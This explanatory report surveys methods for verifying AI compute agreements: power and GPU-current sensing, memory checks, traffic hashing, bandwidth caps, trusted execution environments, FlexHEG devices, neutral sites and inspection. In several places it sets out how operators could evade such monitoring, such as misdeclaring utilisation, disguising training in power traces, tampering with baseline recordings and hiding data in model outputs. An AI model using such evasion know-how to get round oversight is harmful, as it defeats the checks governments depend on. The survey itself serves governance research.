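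Larger operators also have to show how efficiently their chips worked. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to about 90%. If an operator declares that a job ran at 30% of peak speed when it ran at 45%, the job took only two thirds of the declared time, which leaves a third of the chip-hours free for secret work. The verifier could assume that every job ran as efficiently as possible, but then honest operators with slow software couldn't account for all their hours.

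### Closing the gap, and what it discloses

Physical measurements can help to find undeclared work, though each one gives the verifier some information that the proofs were meant to hide.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and hours | The most computing that was possible | The size of the fleet and roughly how busy it is |
| Power meter for the whole site | Training at a site that declared none | The site's activity from second to second |
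| Current sensor on each GPU | Work that differs from the declared kind | What kind of work each GPU does, and when |
| Memory check | That no second model was in memory at that moment | The approximate size of the declared model |
| Hashes of outside network traffic | That declared inputs and outputs match the real ones | The amount and timing of traffic |
| Cap on outside network speed | That the chips can't efficiently join a larger run | Almost nothing about the work |

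*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a site's power meter could reveal AI training. GPUs that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In small experiments, disguised training also took roughly two to four times as much computing. Other machines with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

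A sensor on each GPU gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded the current during declared inference and idle time. A program then flagged any current that didn't match those patterns. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

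An attacker can also tamper with the recording of normal work. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recording, the program no longer detected some hidden training and gave no warning of a fault. A verifier can partly guard against this by running a known training job and checking whether the program detects it. The method suits sites that declare only inference, because at other sites training would be part of normal work.

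Memory checks need less equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest sending a cluster enough random data to fill its spare memory, then asking for it back. If an 80 GB chip holds a declared model that takes up 60 GB, it should be able to store and return 20 GB of random data. If a second model occupied that space, the chip would have no room for the data. The operator could remove the second model before a scheduled check, so the checks must come without warning. They also interrupt normal work.

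How much network traffic reveals depends on where the verifier measures it. Devices on the links between GPUs could capture weights and training data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of the data centre that shares only hashes of what enters and leaves. A verifier could later ask the operator to reveal a few messages and re-run the model on them. The device can't detect work that stays inside the data centre, but a secretly trained model is of little use until it or its outputs leave.

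Capping the speed of the links between groups of chips discloses the least, because the verifier would have to inspect the cables but would never need to see the code, the data or the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of about 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. An outside link of 1 MB a second could carry 250,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each. But a training run spread over several groups has to exchange updates for the whole model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each update is 140 GB and would take 39 hours to send. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the cap would need to be much lower than the speed ordinary training requires.

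These methods apply only to chips the verifier knows about. About 8,000 undeclared H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. Even the lowest estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China are above 8,000.

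## Trusted hardware and neutral verifiers

Proving a whole frontier training run in zero knowledge would take about a hundred times as much computation as the run itself. Checking takes far less if both sides trust a machine or institution to process the private data and report only the result. The candidates range from a protected part of an ordinary processor to a guarded building full of servers.

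### A processor that releases only a verdict

Suppose a neocloud in Johor must keep its Chinese clients to 49% of its GPU-hours. BIS needs a yes or no, and the neocloud wants to keep its customer list private. A trusted execution environment could settle the matter, using the method that *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes for testing secret AI models:

1. BIS and the neocloud agree on a short program that adds up GPU-hours by the client's home country and answers yes or no. Each compiles the source code itself, and both get the same hash.
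2. The neocloud starts the program inside the protected environment. The processor signs an attestation that covers everything from the firmware up to the program, and includes a fresh random number from BIS and a public key created for this session.
3. BIS and the neocloud each compare the attestation with the hashes they expect.
4. The neocloud encrypts its customer list and usage log with the session key. Only the program that both sides have checked can decrypt them.
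5. The program works out the answer, signs it and deletes the data.

BIS learns that the neocloud kept to the limit, but not who its customers are or whether the Chinese share was 48% or 2%. If BIS could repeat the process with other limits, it could find the share to the nearest percentage point with seven yes-or-no answers. The neocloud therefore has to approve the questions as well as the code.

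Both sides still have to trust the processor's maker, which issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of firmware. Those layers are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them and compare hashes. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee holds unless the maker colludes with whoever runs the machine. A Malaysian company dealing with the US government might have little confidence in that guarantee if the maker is American.

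The processor also can't verify that the customer list is accurate. If a company from Shenzhen rents through a shell company in Singapore, the program counts it as Singaporean and signs the wrong answer. BIS would still need auditors to check a sample of the contracts.

### A test with two sets of secrets

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported a test of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Google wanted to protect the model's weights, and MLCommons wanted to keep its questions from Google, because a model trained on them would score too well. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions, ran them inside a protected H100 on Google's cloud, and decrypted the answers. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2 and five test questions.

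Both sides may also have secret code, which makes it hard for them to approve each other's programs. The planned solution would let each side hide parts of its code, while the environment confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. Google's software had too many proprietary parts for this, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

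The test shows that two organisations will trust such a system with real secrets. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the machine. BIS could hardly accept that arrangement from an operator it suspected.

Legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden than the slowdown from the protection, which was small. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% of computing lost. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

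Scale is a harder problem, because the test used one GPU and a frontier training run uses many thousands. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the technique as needing research before governments could rely on it. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many servers. Ordinary customers also can't easily request the protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none offers it through its programming interface.

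The hardware's security record is mixed. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies. Makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but the only way to remove a flaw in the circuits is to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that makers have been trading resistance to physical attack for speed.

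The Johor neocloud could avoid most of the physical risk by running the program on another company's cloud, where the neocloud couldn't touch the machine. A customer list and a usage log fit easily on one server. Using another company's cloud doesn't work for checking what the GPUs compute, because the protected hardware has to sit beside them, in a building the operator controls.

### A secure processor beside each chip

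Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are proposed hardware that could survive in such a building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor, the AI chip and its memory.

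Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, subject to a limit of 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. The processors exchange encrypted counts, add them up, and sign a single statement that the total was below the limit. A regulator would see neither the exact total nor the code.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favors putting the guarantee processor directly in the data path, so that nothing can bypass it. The paper considers the network card a promising place for the processor, partly because a company other than the chip's maker can supply the card. Amazon already makes its own cards for some Nvidia servers.

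A buyer would also want to know that the guarantee processor contains no backdoor. Its design would be public, and inspectors could compare randomly chosen processors with the published design. A device could also contain three processors from different makers and act only when at least two produced the same result.

The device's enclosure could be tamper-evident, showing an inspector that someone has tried to open it, or tamper-responsive, erasing the secret keys as soon as it detects interference. Without the keys, the device can no longer sign anything. A tamper-responsive enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip. The designers want this response to be self-contained, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

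False alarms would be expensive. If faulty sensors destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose ten, together worth up to $340,000.

Enclosures of this kind exist for small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices held the top rating under the relevant US standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. It was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. AI chips also give off far more heat than these processors.

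### How long FlexHEG would take

How long deployment takes depends on how much hardware has to change. Software on the server's CPU would be quickest, but it could only document work, and an operator could run different software instead. New firmware could do more, including requiring a licence, but only the component makers could sign it.

Add-on hardware needs less help from the chip's maker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

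Building the device into new chips would be the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers started now, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. The prototype they mention measures a chip's power use, and nobody seems to have shown a complete device since. They don't give a price, but they guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations ($50 million for a $1 billion data centre) and 20% with strong political backing.

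### Enforcement and remote control

A FlexHEG device could be limited to signing statements, or it could also enforce rules by refusing to run forbidden work. Enforcement brings back the fear of a kill switch. The proposal suggests that each device might block its chip from operating unless it installs a firmware update about every three months. Whoever approves the updates could then shut down a foreign data centre by withholding them.

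The designers' main safeguard is to require approval from several states. Suppose five states share control and four must agree to each update. No state could impose a rule alone, but any two could block an update, which would stop every chip within three months. The devices could instead keep running under the old rules when states disagree, but known security flaws would then go unpatched.

Baker and colleagues describe a licensing system in which a few of the operator's own chips would issue the licences. The verifier would monitor all communication with those chips, so it would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

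*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", but argues that devices limited to verification would give states no new coercive power. That may be true of the device, but a supplier could still refuse to sell more chips to an operator that wouldn't share its signed statements. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on international AI agreements, ranks the loss of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. It presents trusted execution environments as a way to allow verification without that loss.

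Devices also cannot check compliance with some rules, because the same computation can serve a good or a bad purpose. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### A site that both sides guard

Two rival governments might never agree on who should make the trusted processor. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the governments build and secure a neutral data centre together.

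The operator's data centre would first produce commitments to its code, data and models, using either existing confidential-computing features in the AI chips or new devices on the network cables. When the verifier picks a sample, the operator would send the real files to the neutral site. The site would check that the files match the commitments, re-run the sample, apply any secret tests the verifier has supplied, and release only the results.

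Baker and colleagues explain how two parties could guard such a place without trusting each other. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so the operator can't rig the answer. To keep the verifier from taking the files, the operator controls the room. The operator manages every cable, blocks radio signals with metal screening, supervises the staff and checks them for storage devices when they leave.

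A limit on the size of outgoing messages protects large files well. If only 1 kB could leave each day, a 140 GB model would take about 380,000 years to leak. But 1 kB is enough for a customer's name or the main idea behind a training method, so the operator also has to check the content. If the operator knows which test the verifier ran, it can often predict the result and compare it with the message. It can't do that if the test is secret, in which case the site should report only a pass or fail.

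One-way data links would help with the incoming files. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends them for protecting AI models from foreign governments, and finds that companies could build data centres this secure today with proven technology. But those centres would run models for their owners and wouldn't have to satisfy a rival state.

### Keeping the files at home

A company or an army may refuse to send its files to a neutral site, however well guarded. Naci Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, so the checking computers would have to be there too.

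Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first product, which would combine add-on devices in the data centre with a checking cluster that can send out very little data. *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction to the working paper, repeats Cankaya's warning that many pieces still need extensive work.

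Both sides need to trust the chips in the checking computers, wherever those computers are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites an Oxford study from April 2026, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A verifier could avoid using the operator's type of chip if the operator converted its code to run on other hardware. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating the chip in software has an overhead of about 10,000 times, which would make it too slow for anything but tiny samples.

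*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* solves part of this problem with simple optics. Its gateway device sends hashes of the data centre's traffic to the verifier along a glass fibre. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of the light, so it can confirm that only the correct hashes went out. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result to hide a message in it.

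The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. Faster hardware would probably close that gap. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A more serious weakness is that an operator could hide data in a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a 1 TB model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would solve this, because a re-run would expose any change. Some software already produces exactly repeatable answers under fixed conditions.

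### How close the technology is

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI computing, but that most of the technical tools aren't ready.

In a working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, and using several would provide backup if one failed.

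The RAND team found a plausible answer to every problem it identified, but expects that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The most thorough cable taps would require redesigned hardware, and precise sensors might require one device for every AI chip, or millions of devices. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though their success depends on how many employees know a secret and how loyal they are.

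Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install devices outside the AI chips within several months, but new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that the vast majority of methods need years of research, and calls the mutually trusted computers needed for re-running work "a tall order". It suggests substituting physical access, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

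These estimates are more consistent than they look because they cover different tasks. Building and installing a narrow device would take several months, designing and testing a FlexHEG add-on would take two years, and replacing the chips already in use would take up to eight years. All three estimates depend on somebody funding a determined effort. The public results from 2026 are a one-GPU test of a protected model, a software simulation of a gateway and a current sensor on one GPU, so the five years of serious effort have arguably not begun.

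The sensor test had one encouraging result about honest mistakes. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A verifier would notice that immediately and could correct the recordings.

None of these tools helps with chips that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. At known sites, the paper's last resort is to cut the power and keep checking that it stays off, which requires no trust in any chip.

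Inspectors will probably remain necessary for years, although they can't offer the same privacy as a well-designed machine. According to an article in Lawfare, the parties can't examine a person the way they can all examine a program, down to the last byte.

### The approaches compared

The table assumes BIS or a treaty partner is the verifier. The costs are rough and cover different things, so they show only the scale of each approach.

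| Approach | What it discloses | To whom | Trust needed in | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full telemetry | Each GPU's identity, network details and activity | Nvidia, and BIS during audits | Nvidia to limit its use of the data; the operator not to alter the software | Free to operators | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Minimal delay check | Which chip replied, its network address and roughly how far away it is | The landmark's owner; the verifier may get only a pass or fail | The secrecy of the chip's key; the landmarks | Under $1 million over several years for a small network; up to $12.5 million a year by a higher estimate | Rough prototype on an H100; a secure version probably needs new firmware |
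| Zero-knowledge proof | How many chips passed, or that declared work followed a rule | The verifier; landmarks still see addresses | The proof program and the source of the measurements | Little computing for location; about $16 billion for a whole frontier training run | Researchers have tested the parts, but not a full system for AI chips |
| Protected hardware | A signed verdict | Whoever the parties choose | The maker, the firmware and the physical protection | Under 7% of speed for existing features; no published price for FlexHEG | One-GPU test in 2026; from under two years to eight for FlexHEG |
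| Neutral site | The result of each check | Both parties | Each side's own guards; the checking computers | No published price; needs a secure building and its own AI chips | Nobody has built one; perhaps five years of serious effort |
| On-site inspection | The whole site and its records | The inspectors and their government | The inspectors to keep secrets; the operator not to stage the visit | Little equipment but a lot of labour | Available now |
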